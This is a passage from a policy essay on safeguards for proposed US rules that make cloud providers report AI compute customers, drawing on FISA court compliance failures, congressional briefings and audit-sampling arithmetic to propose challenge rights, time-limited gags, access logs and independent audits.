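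A provider may also compete with the customers it reports on. Google rents computing power to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Google's Gemini, and Amazon and Microsoft also build their own models. A rival could use the training dates and expected compute that the 2024 proposal asked for to guess when a customer's next model would appear and how large it would be. Katten now advises data centers to obtain statements from customers about how they use the computing power, including for model training, and to write audit rights into contracts. This is sensible advice for complying with the rule, but it could give a competitor a contractual right to inspect a developer's work.

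### Five ways to protect an objection

#### A challenge without penalty

A company should have a short period, perhaps 14 days, to contest a demand, and it should have to preserve the records during that time. Fines should start only if it disobeys a judge's ruling, and the judge should be able to suspend them during an appeal. Yahoo had the right to appeal, but the proposed fine would have made an appeal ruinous.

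BIS may reply that a front company could use the challenge to buy time. That would be true of chips already installed, because the customer could keep training during the dispute, so a judge would need the power to limit the customer's access immediately. The risk is much smaller for new shipments, because the supplier can hold the chips until the dispute ends, and an evader gains nothing from the delay.

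The presumption should have an exception for data centers with a good reason to withhold customer records from their suppliers. Such a data center could send the records to a neutral reviewer, who would tell the supplier only whether any customer was restricted. If none was, the presumption would not apply, and the supplier could ship without seeing the records.

#### Delayed notice

Under the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, a federal agency that wants someone's bank records must usually notify the customer first. The customer has 10 days after receiving the notice in person, or 14 days after the agency mails it, to object in court. If the notice would endanger an investigation, a judge can delay it for up to 90 days and can extend the delay. The act has exceptions for intelligence work and for the suspicious-activity reports that banks must keep secret. It also protects only individuals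 and partnerships of up to five people, so a developer operating as a company would not qualify.

A compute law could keep the procedure and extend it to companies. BIS would notify a customer when it demanded the customer's file, unless a judge agreed that the customer might be a front. Routine reports would need only a standing notice in the rental contract listing what the provider reports and how often, since a notice for each monthly report would add paperwork without telling customers anything new.

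#### A time limit on gags

BIS should have to ask a judge for a gag order, and the gag should end after 90 days unless BIS presents current facts to justify another 90. Some investigations of front companies will take years, and BIS could keep renewing the gags in those cases. The burden should stay on the government because a gag with no end date continues even if every official forgets about it. Merrill's gag lasted nine years after the FBI stopped asking for the records.

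#### Published counts

Congress should state that providers may publish exactly how many demands they receive and challenge, how many reports they file, and how many customers they turn away because of the rule. If a provider reported 400 customers in a year and only three needed a license, readers would have good reason to suspect defensive reporting. A provider with few customers could write "one to nine" instead of an exact number to avoid identifying anyone. The range should start at one so that readers can tell a company with no demands from one with several.

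The government's winning argument against Twitter is weaker here, because BIS has already announced that it controls access to compute above a published threshold worldwide. Someone trying to evade the controls therefore gains little from learning that a particular data center files reports. BIS could ask a judge to delay the release of any figure that would expose an investigation.

#### A barrier inside the provider

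Compliance staff should keep customers' reports in a separate system, log everyone who opens them, and never share them with the teams that build or sell the provider's own models. Amazon accepted a similar restriction in its retail business. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that Amazon employees had used data about independent sellers to develop competing products, and in December 2022 Amazon promised the European Commission not to use sellers' private data that way.

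A barrier can't keep information from executives who run both businesses. It also can't hide what the provider learns from its own billing records, such as how many chips a customer rents. But the most sensitive facts need not pass through the provider. The provider could report the customer's identity and chip use, while the customer sent details of the model directly to the Commerce Department. The government would lose little, because the provider could not have verified most of those details.

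### What a small developer could use

Suppose four founders in Singapore rent 200 H100s to train a model that reads medical scans. Their data center mistakes one of them for a shareholder in a restricted Chinese company who has the same name, and ends the contract under a termination clause of the kind Katten recommends.

The right to challenge a demand would not directly help the customers, because no demand was addressed to them. The data center could sue, but at $2 per chip-hour their contract brings in less than $300,000 a month, and a lawsuit could cost more than that. Merrill was able to fight for 11 years because the ACLU, and later a Yale Law School clinic, represented him.

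Notice would help most, provided that customers received it when a private company turned them away as well as when BIS asked for their file. American credit law already requires a lender that rejects someone because of a credit report to say so and name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute mistakes, which the agency generally has to investigate within 30 days. The four founders could send a passport and a share register to an office outside BIS, without a lawyer, and get a decision within perhaps ten working days. The data center would be more willing to take them back if it could use that decision as a defense against penalties. A front company could submit forged papers, so the office would have to check documents against official registers.

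An automatic end to gags would also work without any effort from customers, and they could send the details of their model directly to the government if the law allowed it. Published counts would mostly help them through others, such as a trade association or a journalist who noticed that one provider rejected far more customers than its competitors. Customers can also object to the rule itself before January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies raise their concerns through trade associations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security lets commenters file a confidential version alongside the public one. A small firm could therefore describe a lost contract without telling its competitors who had dropped it.

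## Check compliance without relying on the agency's own account

A cloud provider can object when BIS demands a customer's file, but it cannot see who opens the file afterwards or why, so someone else has to check. In surveillance, that job fell to the FISA court. According to *FISA Violations*, a summary of failures that the court's judges complained about, the court cannot independently verify that the agencies obey its rules, so it relies on the government to report violations. The government has reported many, but often years after they began.

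### The phone-records alert list

Under the court's 2006 order, analysts could search the bulk phone records only from numbers that they had specific reasons to link to a listed terrorist group. Each time the NSA asked the court to renew the order, it had to describe how it was following it. On August 18, 2006, the NSA described an "alert list" of 3,980 phone numbers, which its computers compared every day with the new records arriving from the phone companies. It told the court that every foreign number on the list had met this standard for suspicion, and that every domestic number either had the court's approval or had been in direct contact with a foreign number that met the standard. The NSA gave a similar description in every later report up to December 2008.

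The description was wrong from the start. The list held every number that interested the NSA's counterterrorism analysts, whether or not anyone had checked it against the standard. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), the list had grown to 17,835 numbers by mid-January 2009, and only 1,935, about 11 percent, met the standard. The system alerted the counterterrorism staff when a new call record matched any number on the list, although they were supposed to go no further unless that number met the standard.

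Outsiders discovered the problem almost by accident. The Justice Department (2009) told the court that the list came up at an NSA briefing its lawyers attended, and that they emailed the agency the same day to check whether they had understood how it worked. The department reported the problem to the court on January 15, 2009. The NSA explained that some of its staff had thought the court's rule applied only to "archived" records, not to records on their way into the archive. Judge Walton wrote that this interpretation "strains credulity", because the NSA decided when to archive a record and so could have made the rule optional.

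The errors in the 2006 description may not have been deliberate. The NSA lawyer who drafted it had asked colleagues to make sure that everything in it was true, and none of them corrected it. The NSA later told the court that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. An agency in that position can't give an accurate account of itself, even if its lawyers are honest.

Walton also learned of other violations. In April 2008, 31 analysts had searched the phone records with 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked, without realizing which database they were using. The NSA retrained them and changed the software so that analysts had to acknowledge that they were opening the phone records. Two analysts then searched with another 280 unchecked numbers between December 2008 and January 2009. In February 2009, NSA engineers found that a different tool had been searching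 the records improperly since May 2006.

On March 2, 2009, Walton concluded that the safeguards had "never functioned effectively". He wrote that the court had to "rely heavily on the government to monitor this program" and that he no longer had confidence in the government. He let the NSA keep collecting the records but barred analysts from searching them without court approval, except when there was an imminent threat to life. By October 30, he was renewing the program and letting authorized analysts share their results with trained colleagues, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

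### What the NSA's own sample left out

Walton's court had also ordered the government to look for problems in a similar program that collected records about Americans' internet messages, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *FISA Docket PR-TT ---- (Walton, J.) (May 2009)*. A review that the NSA finished in August 2009 showed that the agency had been collecting unauthorized types of data since the court first approved the program in 2004, and that virtually every record contained some of that data.

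The next disclosure concerned Section 702. Since 2008 the court had approved the program on the understanding that the NSA collected individual messages to or from a target, or messages that mentioned the target's address or number. On May 2, 2011, the government told the court in a letter headed "Clarification" that the NSA's upstream collection, which intercepted traffic on the main internet cables, took whole "transactions". A transaction can bundle many messages, as when someone opens a webmail inbox, and the NSA kept the entire bundle if one message in it referred to a target.

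Judge Bates complained in a footnote to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of October 3, 2011, that the government had disclosed a "substantial misrepresentation" about the scope of a major program for the third time in less than three years. The other two concerned the phone records and internet records programs.

Bates spent the summer of 2011 asking how many purely domestic messages the NSA had collected, meaning messages with everyone involved in the United States. The agency took a random sample of 50,440 of the 13.25 million transactions it had collected through this method in six months, and analysts went through them by hand. Of these, 5,081 were bundles, and ten of the bundles contained a purely domestic message. The NSA calculated that it collected between 2,000 and 10,000 bundles containing purely domestic messages each year.

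But the analysts had not looked for domestic messages in the other 90 percent of the sample, the transactions with only one message. When the court asked about these, the NSA reviewed them further but gave no estimate, arguing only that the share of domestic messages should be no higher than among the bundles. The court then made its own estimate by applying the share found among the bundles, 10 in 5,081 or 0.197 percent, to about 11.9 million single-message transactions, which gave about 23,000 domestic messages in six months. The NSA could therefore have been collecting as many as 46,000 a year, several times the number it had reported for the bundles. This figure is an upper limit because it uses the highest share that the NSA thought plausible.

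In four months, the judges learned more from the sample than they had from three years of official descriptions. But the agency had decided what to look for, which left a gap in the sample, and the court found the gap only because someone read the method closely. Bates held that the NSA's rules for handling the bundles violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The agency then rewrote the rules, shortened the time it kept the data and prohibited analysts from searching the data for Americans. The court approved the new rules in November 2011.

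### Searches outside the audit system

NSA analysts broke the new prohibition on searching the upstream data for Americans. On October 24, 2016, two days before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's deadline for ruling on that year's certification, the government told the court that analysts had been running these searches much more often than it had disclosed. The NSA's inspector general and its compliance office had both been examining the searches, but government lawyers mentioned neither review when they appeared before the court on October 4. In the court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2017), Judge Rosemary Collyer blamed this omission on an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA.

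The reviews were also narrow. The inspector general had studied only three months of 2015, a subset of the NSA's systems, and searches for Americans whom the agency was already monitoring under other parts of the surveillance law. Neither review covered search tools that did not connect to the NSA's query audit system. Some systems included the upstream data in every search unless the analyst opted out, and Collyer thought requiring analysts to opt in would have prevented more violations. In March 2017, nearly five months after notifying the court, the NSA was still trying to identify every tool that could search the data. In April the government reported that the NSA had mislabeled some upstream messages as coming from internet providers, so analysts had probably searched them without knowing that the prohibition applied.

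At the end of March 2017 the government decided to stop collecting messages that merely mentioned a target and to destroy the upstream data it already held. Collyer approved the narrower program on April 26 and lifted the prohibition on searching for Americans, because the NSA would no longer collect the most troubling types of bundle. emptywheel's *NSA's Unsatisfying Response to Rosemary Collyer's Lack of Candor Accusations* (2017) argues that the system had been out of control since at least 2015 and that the NSA let the prohibited searches continue for two more years. If that criticism is right, the NSA needed a rule for when to shut down a failing system, in addition to telling the court sooner.

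### The FBI's improper searches

The FBI may search Section 702 data for information about an American only if it reasonably expects to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had already ordered the FBI to comply better with this standard when Judge Rudolph Contreras reviewed the program in April 2022. His opinion, which the government released on May 19, 2023, disclosed more than 278,000 improper searches. Lawfare's *FISA Court's Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained* reports his warning that the court might have to limit how many FBI staff had access to the data.

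One analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, on the theory that a foreign government was trying to influence it. The Justice Department found that only eight of the names or addresses had strong enough ties to foreign influence, according to a passage of the opinion quoted by the Cato Institute. Other searches concerned people connected with the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol. The Anchorage Daily News' *FBI misused surveillance tool on Jan. 6 suspects, BLM arrestees and others* (2023) also reports a set of improper searches in which no one opened a raw message.

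The total is also hard to interpret. *FBI Warrantless Searches of US Persons under FISA Over Reported* (2022) explains that when an agent runs many search terms together for one reason, the FBI's published figures count each term as a separate search. If the court's total follows the same method, the analyst's one decision about the donors added 19,000 to it. The number of bad decisions could therefore be far smaller than 278,000, though each person whose name an agent searched would have reason to want that search counted separately.

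### The case for self-reporting, and the 99 percent claim

Government staff found the violations in all four cases. Justice Department lawyers noticed the alert list, the government volunteered the letter about bundled messages, and the NSA's own reviewers found the prohibited searches. The 278,000 figure came from the government's evaluation of the FBI, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Defenders conclude from this that the system worked. In expert testimony published by the law firm Alston & Bird, the law professor Peter Swire traced the court's series of compliance orders and argued that the court provides effective oversight.

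The judges did force changes. Walton took away the NSA's free access to the phone records, and Bates's ruling led to stricter rules within two months. In 2021 the FBI changed its software so that agents had to opt in to searching Section 702 data, the kind of design that Collyer had recommended to the NSA. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), which summarizes a report by the PCLOB's staff, the FBI's searches for Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025. The summary presents the decline as continuous, but Lovelace (2026), in *Kash Patel Embraces Big Brother*, reports that the searches rose 34 percent in 2025, which puts the 2024 figure at about 5,500. The PCLOB's staff also worried that the reforms had made agents reluctant to run proper searches.

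The defense rests on the violations that officials noticed, and nobody knows how many they missed. The reporting delays were also long. The alert list ran for more than two and a half years before the court heard about it, long enough for a judge to renew a 90-day program ten times. The court approved Section 702 collection for nearly three years without knowing about the bundles.

In 2026 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau's searches were "over 99 percent compliant", and he attributed the figure to the FISA court. He also described a "continuous double audit" of every search. Published figures are slightly lower. The March fact sheet gives 98.9 percent, the PCLOB staff found 98.5 percent, and IBTimes UK reports that the Justice Department's inspector general found 98.6 percent for the year to April 2025. If any of these figures is right, the FBI has improved greatly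 since the searches that Contreras described.

The inspector general was less confident than Patel. In October 2025 the inspector general's office reported that the FBI's audit staff was too small and that the bureau was merging it into another division. The office could not conclude that the FBI's problems were "entirely in the past". Laperruque argues that no auditor could have reviewed the filtered searches at issue in the unpublished March 2026 ruling, because agents did not log them.

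Unlogged searches can make the published compliance rate much too high. At a compliance rate of 98.5 percent, about 110 of 7,400 logged searches are improper. Suppose agents had also run 2,000 unlogged filtered searches, a hypothetical number, without the required approval. Compliance would then be about 78 percent, but the published rate would still be 98.5 percent. The Justice Department now treats filtering as an additional search, and the FBI records it, which should make later figures more reliable.

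Tuccille (2026) reports in *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702* that the FBI had 39,650 unreleased pages that might concern violations of the safeguards. The FBI disclosed this in a lawsuit brought by the Cato Institute and planned to release the first 128 pages in August. Some of the pages may be duplicates or routine paperwork. Tuccille also cites a sharp rise in 2025 in "sensitive" searches, which concern journalists and political or religious organizations. A compliance percentage gives an improper search for a journalist the same weight as a missing form, and it does not reveal sensitive searches that followed the rules.

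### What a compute log should record

A compute scheme can avoid much of this trouble if officials set up the audit before the files accumulate. Officials could misuse the files by looking up a former employer's competitor, giving a customer list to an agency with no role in export controls, or keeping records a judge had ordered them to delete.

The log should record every time a person or program reads a customer's file. Each entry should give the customer, reader, time, case number and reason, and note whether anyone copied the data elsewhere. The log should cover automated comparisons as fully as manual searches. If BIS checked every new customer against a watchlist each night, as the NSA did with phone numbers, the log would need a reason for each name on the watchlist as well as an entry for each match.

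Engineers should build the logging into the database that stores the files, not the search tools that analysts use, so that an analyst using a new tool still leaves an entry. Narrowing a list of results to one company should also create an entry, even if the agency's lawyers don't consider that a "search". A second copy of the log should go immediately to an office that BIS does not control, so that nobody at BIS can delete an entry without creating a mismatch between the copies.

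### How many accesses an auditor has to check

An auditor can examine a random sample of accesses instead of all of them. If 1 percent of accesses are improper, a sample of 299 gives the auditor a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation, because the chance that all 299 are proper is 0.99 to the 299th power, or just under 5 percent. If only 0.1 percent are improper, the auditor needs a sample of 2,995 for the same chance.

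| Share of accesses that are improper | Sample needed for a 95 percent chance of finding one | Auditor's time at two hours per access |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 | About 60 hours |
| 1 percent | 299 | About 600 hours |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | About 6,000 hours |
| 0.01 percent | 29,956 | About 60,000 hours |

The sample size depends on the violation rate and hardly at all on the length of the log. An auditor needs to check 299 accesses whether BIS has logged 50,000 or 5 million. The 600 hours this takes is about a third of a year's work for one person, which Congress could easily fund. Detecting a violation rate of 0.1 percent would take about three full-time auditors, which is affordable for a program that holds commercial secrets from around the world.

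An auditor could have found violations in the NSA's 2009 alert list by checking a few entries. Only 11 percent of the numbers met the court's standard, so an auditor who picked one at random and asked for the evidence behind it would have had an 89 percent chance of finding a violation. Checking three numbers would have raised the chance of finding at least one to more than 99.8 percent. The audit would have taken an afternoon, but the auditor would have needed the list itself and the evidence for each number checked, rather than the NSA's description of them.

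If an auditor samples 299 accesses and finds them all proper, the auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 percent of all accesses are improper. In a log of 100,000 accesses, there could still be several hundred violations. The calculation assumes that the auditor recognizes every violation in the sample. If plausible but false reasons fool the auditor half the time, a sample of 598 is needed for the same conclusion.

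The auditor should choose which accesses to review and what to ask about each one. The NSA's 2011 sample was random, but its analysts ignored the category that probably held most of the domestic messages. The auditor should also draw separate samples of log entries and of decisions, counting each decision once however many names it involved. A random sample of entries will quickly reveal a large improper search like the one for the donors, because such a search fills thousands of lines in the log. But it may miss an official who looks up one company for a friend, so the auditor needs both samples.

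### Violations that a sample misses

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare, serious violations. If a log contains only one improper access, an auditor would have to check 95 percent of the entries to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. To look for such violations, the auditor should deliberately choose suspicious entries, such as large downloads, files opened by someone with no case involving that customer, and accesses by officials who used to work for a competing cloud provider.

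An auditor who only samples the log will miss any search that was never logged. The NSA's reviewers missed whole tools in 2016 for this reason. An auditor can check for unlogged searches by running, say, 50 searches through every tool that reaches the customer files and checking that the log contains all 50. BIS would also have to give the auditor a complete list of its systems, which the auditor should compare with what the engineers who maintain the database report. Copies are harder to track, because once an analyst exports a customer list to a spreadsheet and emails it, the log shows the export but not who read the attachment.

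An auditor could compare BIS's records with those of the companies that report to it, a check the phone program lacked in practice. These companies keep copies of what they send and have less reason to stay silent than the phone companies did. Each year the auditor could ask 20 suppliers and data centers how many reports they filed and how many demands they received, then compare their answers with the BIS log. If a supplier in Taiwan has a letter from BIS demanding three customer files and the log lists no such demand, someone has obtained records outside the system. The comparison would work only if gag orders allowed companies to answer the auditor.

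An access audit also can't show that the information in a file is true. An official could open the wrong company's file for a legitimate reason and log the access correctly. The FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page contained inaccurate information, and finding that kind of error requires someone to read the evidence behind the claims.

### Who should audit, and what should happen after a false answer

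The Commerce Department's inspector general is the obvious auditor. Inspectors general work inside a department, but they choose their own investigations, can read the department's records, and report to Congress as well as to the department's head. They can also subpoena documents from private companies. The heads of some departments, including Justice, Defense and Treasury, can stop an inspector general's audit on national security grounds, but Congress did not give the Commerce Secretary that power. The Justice Department's inspector general showed what such an audit can find by sampling 29 wiretap applications.

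In the 2016 case, the NSA's inspector general was examining the prohibited searches, but the court learned of the review only when the government's lawyers chose to mention it. A compute auditor should therefore send findings directly to the judge who approves bulk demands, on the same day that BIS receives them. BIS could reply within two weeks, but it should not be able to delay the report. The auditor's authority should also cover any other office that uses the files, such as the Treasury Department or the National Security Council.

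Penalties are simplest for deliberate lies. A knowingly false statement to a federal agency can already bring five years in prison, and a false statement under oath is perjury. In January 2009 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) asked who in the executive branch had known about the alert list. It raised the possibility of contempt proceedings or a referral to investigators, but no punishment became public. An FBI lawyer who altered an email during the Page investigation pleaded guilty in 2020 and received a year's probation.

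The 2006 description of the alert list was apparently a mistake that nobody corrected, so criminal law would not have helped. For compute reporting, a named BIS official should sign each description that goes to a judge or auditor, after confirming it with the engineers who run the system. Anyone who learns that the description is wrong should have five working days to correct it. Anyone who misses that deadline should be disciplined, and deliberately concealing the error should be a crime.

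Harsh penalties could make officials hide mistakes, which matters because self-reporting uncovered most of the violations in the surveillance cases. In the United States, pilots who report an accidental violation to a confidential aviation safety program within ten days generally avoid a penalty. BIS staff who report their own errors before the auditor finds them could get similar protection, except for deliberate misuse.

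The agency should still face a consequence, even for an honest mistake. Walton's 2009 order is a good model because it left the records in place but removed the freedom to search them. If an audit of compute reports found that more than 1 percent of accesses were improper, or that a tool was missing from the log, BIS analysts could lose routine access and need an independent reviewer's approval to open each file. In urgent cases, they could open a file first and give notice by the next business day. BIS would regain routine access after the auditor drew a new sample and found the problem fixed.

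## Inform enough of the legislature

An auditor can find that BIS officials opened files improperly, and a judge can restrict their access, but only Congress can change what BIS may collect. Legislators can change those rules sensibly only if enough of them know how the agency uses its power. When Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, the members of four committees had received reports on the bulk collection of phone records, but many of their colleagues voted without knowing about it.

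### What a briefed member can do

The intelligence committees do most of their work in closed hearings. A member who learns something troubling there can question officials about it behind closed doors, but can't ask a university engineer whether their answers make sense, and can't tell voters. The member's own staff often can't help, because few have the necessary clearance.

In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only eight people about a covert action: the two party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. The Bush administration used similarly small briefings for the warrantless surveillance it began in October 2001. After one of them, in July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter. He wrote that he was neither a technician nor a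 lawyer and could not consult his staff, so he could not evaluate the program, let alone endorse it. He released the letter in December 2005, after the New York Times had exposed the program. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, replied that Rockefeller had voiced support during the briefings. Both accounts could be true, since a legislator who has heard only the agency's description has little basis for objecting.

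Agencies have reasons for keeping the group small. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Intelligence Oversight in Congress* (2019) describes a widespread belief among intelligence officials that Congress cannot keep secrets and wants information for political purposes. The belief has some basis. Senator Patrick Leahy left the Senate committee in 1987 after letting a reporter read an unclassified draft of its report on secret arms sales to Iran. But a contractor exposed the phone program, and the members who had known about it for years kept it secret.

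### The 2010 and 2011 renewals

Section 215 was due to expire at the end of 2009. That September the chairman of the House committee asked the Justice Department for a document that members could read before they voted on renewal. The U.S. Department of Justice (2009) sent a five-page classified paper on December 14, and wrote in the covering letter that all members of Congress should have access to it. Officials wrote in the paper that telephone companies handed over records of "substantially all of the telephone calls" they carried, including calls between two people in the United States.

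The department let members read the paper only in a secure room in the committee's offices, for a limited period, while committee staff watched. They could not copy it, and any notes had to stay in the room. The only staff who could see it were cleared employees of the intelligence committee, the Judiciary Committee and the party leaders. A member from outside those groups would therefore have read it without an adviser of their own.

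The paper also described the program's failures much less candidly than its size. Nine months earlier, Judge Walton had found that the safeguards had never worked properly. The department told members about "technical compliance problems and human implementation errors", and added that nobody had found bad faith. The published text does not disclose how few of the numbers on the NSA's alert list met the court's standard, though some passages remain blacked out and members may have read more.

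Members had almost no time to use what they read. Congress had extended Section 215 to the end of February 2010 to allow more debate. The Senate committee's leaders told their colleagues on February 23 that the paper was available, and the Senate passed the renewal the next day. The House chairman told House members on February 24, and the House passed it on February 25.

In 2011 the House committee did not tell other members about the paper. The U.S. Department of Justice (2011) sent both committees an updated version on February 2, again so that they could show it to every member. The Senate committee notified senators six days later. According to Common Dreams (2013), Representative Justin Amash, a Michigan Republican first elected in 2010, confirmed with the House committee that it had not made the document available to members outside the committee. He guessed that the committee wanted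 to protect the renewal. Representative Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat who had been in the House since 1999, had not heard of the paper either, according to IVN's *Justin Amash Claims Documents Were Withheld on NSA Programs*.

The blog emptywheel (2013) counted 65 members who voted for the 2011 renewal and had no way of knowing they were continuing the program. The House passed the renewal in May by 250 to 153, so it would have failed if 49 supporters had voted no. A spokeswoman for the committee said its chairman, Mike Rogers, had invited all members to classified briefings before the vote. Amash compared such briefings to Twenty Questions, because a member who doesn't know a program exists can't ask about it.

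The best evidence of whether the 65 would have voted differently is a vote in July 2013, when everyone knew about the program. The House still rejected Amash's proposal to end the bulk collection, by 217 to 205. Members had also heard from angry constituents by then, so the vote reflects public pressure as well as knowledge. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Fractured Consensus Seen in House Vote on Surveillance*, Steven Aftergood doubted that any intelligence program could last long with 49 percent of the House against it, and Congress ended this one two years later.

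### The claim that all three branches approved

Defenders of the phone program argue that the executive ran it, the courts authorized it and Congress renewed it, so it was not unchecked. The Senate Intelligence Committee's (2013) report on its own work described the program as a central focus of the committee's oversight since 2006. The Judiciary committees of both chambers also received regular reports, and every senator could read about the program before each renewal. From early 2007, the Justice Department gave all four intelligence and judiciary committees its significant filings and the court's orders. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee from 2009, therefore had good reason to say that Congress knew about the program.

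The claim is much stronger for the Senate than for the House. It is also weaker for the program's early years, because the four committees did not all have the original application and order until December 2008, two and a half years after the court signed the order. Even legislators who knew about the program could not debate it in the ordinary way. The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in its public reports on the 2009 and 2011 bills that its changes would not restrict activities the FISA court had approved. Voters could not have guessed that this sentence protected the program, though senators who had read the classified paper knew it did.

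The requirement that members go to a secure room also matters less than its defenders and critics tend to assume. Harry Reid, then the Senate majority leader, said that senators had every opportunity to learn about the programs, and some of them evidently didn't take it. Members face hundreds of votes a year and have little reason to spend an afternoon reading something they can't discuss afterwards. An agency that wants informed consent has to make the information easy to get and possible to use.

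### Wyden's question

Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Senate committee, knew about the bulk collection and opposed it. On the Senate floor in May 2011, he warned that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how the government had interpreted the Patriot Act, but he could not tell them what the interpretation was. He later asked the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, to clarify public remarks about the agency's data on Americans and got no satisfactory answer. So he decided to ask James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, at the committee's public hearing on March 12, 2013. Wyden (2013) explained in *Wyden Statement Responding to Director Clapper’s Statements About Collection on Americans* that he sent the question to Clapper's office a day ahead.

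MPR News' *Senate critic says intelligence chief contradicted himself* (2013) reports that Wyden asked whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans". Clapper answered, "No, sir." When Wyden pressed him, Clapper added that the agency might sometimes do so inadvertently, "but not wittingly". At the time, the NSA was receiving the call records of millions of Americans every day under a court order.

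Wyden's staff asked Clapper's office to correct the answer. According to PolitiFact, Clapper's staff declined to do so publicly until after the Snowden leaks. On June 6 Clapper told a reporter that he had meant the NSA did not pore through citizens' emails. A few days later he told NBC that he had given the "least untruthful" answer he could. In a letter to Feinstein on June 21, Clapper (2013) called his answer "clearly erroneous" and wrote that he "simply didn't think of" Section 215. He added that he could correct the record openly only because the government had since declassified the program. The letter is hard to reconcile with what he told NBC, since an official who chooses the least untruthful answer must have the truth in mind.

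Wyden could have told the truth on the Senate floor. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. But the Senate can punish its members, and Wyden would probably have lost his committee seat and the access to classified information that came with it. He could also have asked the committee to vote for disclosure, but its leaders supported the program and its secrecy, so he would almost certainly have lost the vote.

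Aftergood made a less familiar criticism in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Clapper “Lie,” and the Senate Intelligence Committee*. Every member of the committee already knew the true answer, so Clapper deceived the public rather than the committee, and the committee let the false answer stand. Aftergood thought it could at least have announced, without giving specifics, that the hearing record contained errors and that nobody should rely on it. In defense of both Clapper and the committee, any hint that "no" was the wrong answer would have revealed much of the secret. Clapper could still have offered to answer in a closed session, which would also have aroused suspicion but would not have been false.

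### The interrogation report

The Senate committee pressed much harder over the CIA's treatment of prisoners. Until September 2006 the CIA had told only the committee's leaders about its secret detention program, and it briefed the other members only hours before President Bush announced the program. In December 2007 the New York Times reported that the agency had destroyed videotapes of two prisoners' interrogations. Committee staff read the cables describing those sessions and found the treatment far harsher than the CIA had described. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full investigation.

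The CIA made the staff work in a building it controlled in northern Virginia, on a computer network it had set up. It supplied more than six million pages without an index. In 2010 the staff noticed that more than 900 documents they had been able to read were gone. They also found an internal CIA review that, according to Feinstein, supported some of the committee's conclusions that the agency officially disputed. They took a printed copy of part of the review back to the Senate.

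In January 2014 the CIA's director, John Brennan, told Feinstein that his staff had searched the committee's side of the network to find out how it got the review. The agency's acting general counsel also referred the committee's staff to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. Feinstein described the search and the referral on the Senate floor in March. Brennan denied that the CIA had hacked into the committee's computers. In July the agency's inspector general found that five CIA employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files, and Brennan apologized. The Justice Department charged nobody on either side.

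In December 2014 the committee published a redacted summary, about 500 pages long, of its roughly 6,700-page report. It concluded that the CIA had misled Congress and the White House, and that the agency's harsh methods had not been effective at getting intelligence. The committee's Republicans, who had withdrawn from the inquiry in 2009, published a rebuttal in which they objected, among other things, that the staff had interviewed no CIA officers. That is a serious gap, although those officers were under criminal investigation for much of the time.

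The committee succeeded because it had the original cables, staff who could spend years on them and a chair willing to fight the agency in public. Even so, it began the full inquiry only after a newspaper had exposed the destruction of the tapes and President Obama had ended the program.

### Why committees defer

In a 1984 article, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways for a legislature to oversee an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems by holding hearings, reading reports and inspecting a sample of the agency's work. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups see what an agency does, complain and seek a remedy, and they step in when someone complains. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms, because patrols take up time with problems that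 bother no voter, whereas answering a complaint earns a legislator someone's gratitude. A Congress that seems to neglect an agency may therefore be overseeing it efficiently.

Secrecy breaks this arrangement because people don't complain when they don't know that an agency has their records, as the phone companies' customers didn't before 2013. Congress is left with patrols, which legislators have the least reason to carry out.

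Amy Zegart, in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, attributes poor oversight to limited expertise and weak power over the budget, and argues that Congress brought both on itself through electoral incentives and fights over turf. A legislator from a farming state gains votes by mastering crop subsidies, but few voters reward years spent learning how the NSA works. Committees that control spending do not want to share that control, so both chambers have repeatedly refused to let the intelligence committees appropriate money, according to Mother Jones. In *Eyes on Spies*, Zegart compared intelligence with other fields and found that Congress oversees it considerably less. She blames the institution, not particular parties or personalities, which implies that electing more conscientious members would not be enough.

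The surveillance record mostly fits these theories. Congress investigated the CIA in 1975, the interrogation tapes in 2007 and the phone program in 2013, each time after journalists raised the alarm. But when a committee on patrol persuades an agency to drop a bad idea, the public may never find out, so the known cases probably make the committees look worse than they are. Wyden is also an exception to Zegart's account, because he spent years on a subject that brought him little credit until 2013.

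### What Congress can see of the compute reports

The Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee are the main committees overseeing BIS. They hold most of their hearings in public, and companies affected by export controls lobby them frequently, so "fire alarm" oversight, which relies on outside complaints, works better here than in intelligence. American chip makers and cloud companies will complain about a costly demand. But a Malaysian hospital that loses its rented chips has no member of Congress to complain to, and the American supplier that turned it away may prefer not to mention it.

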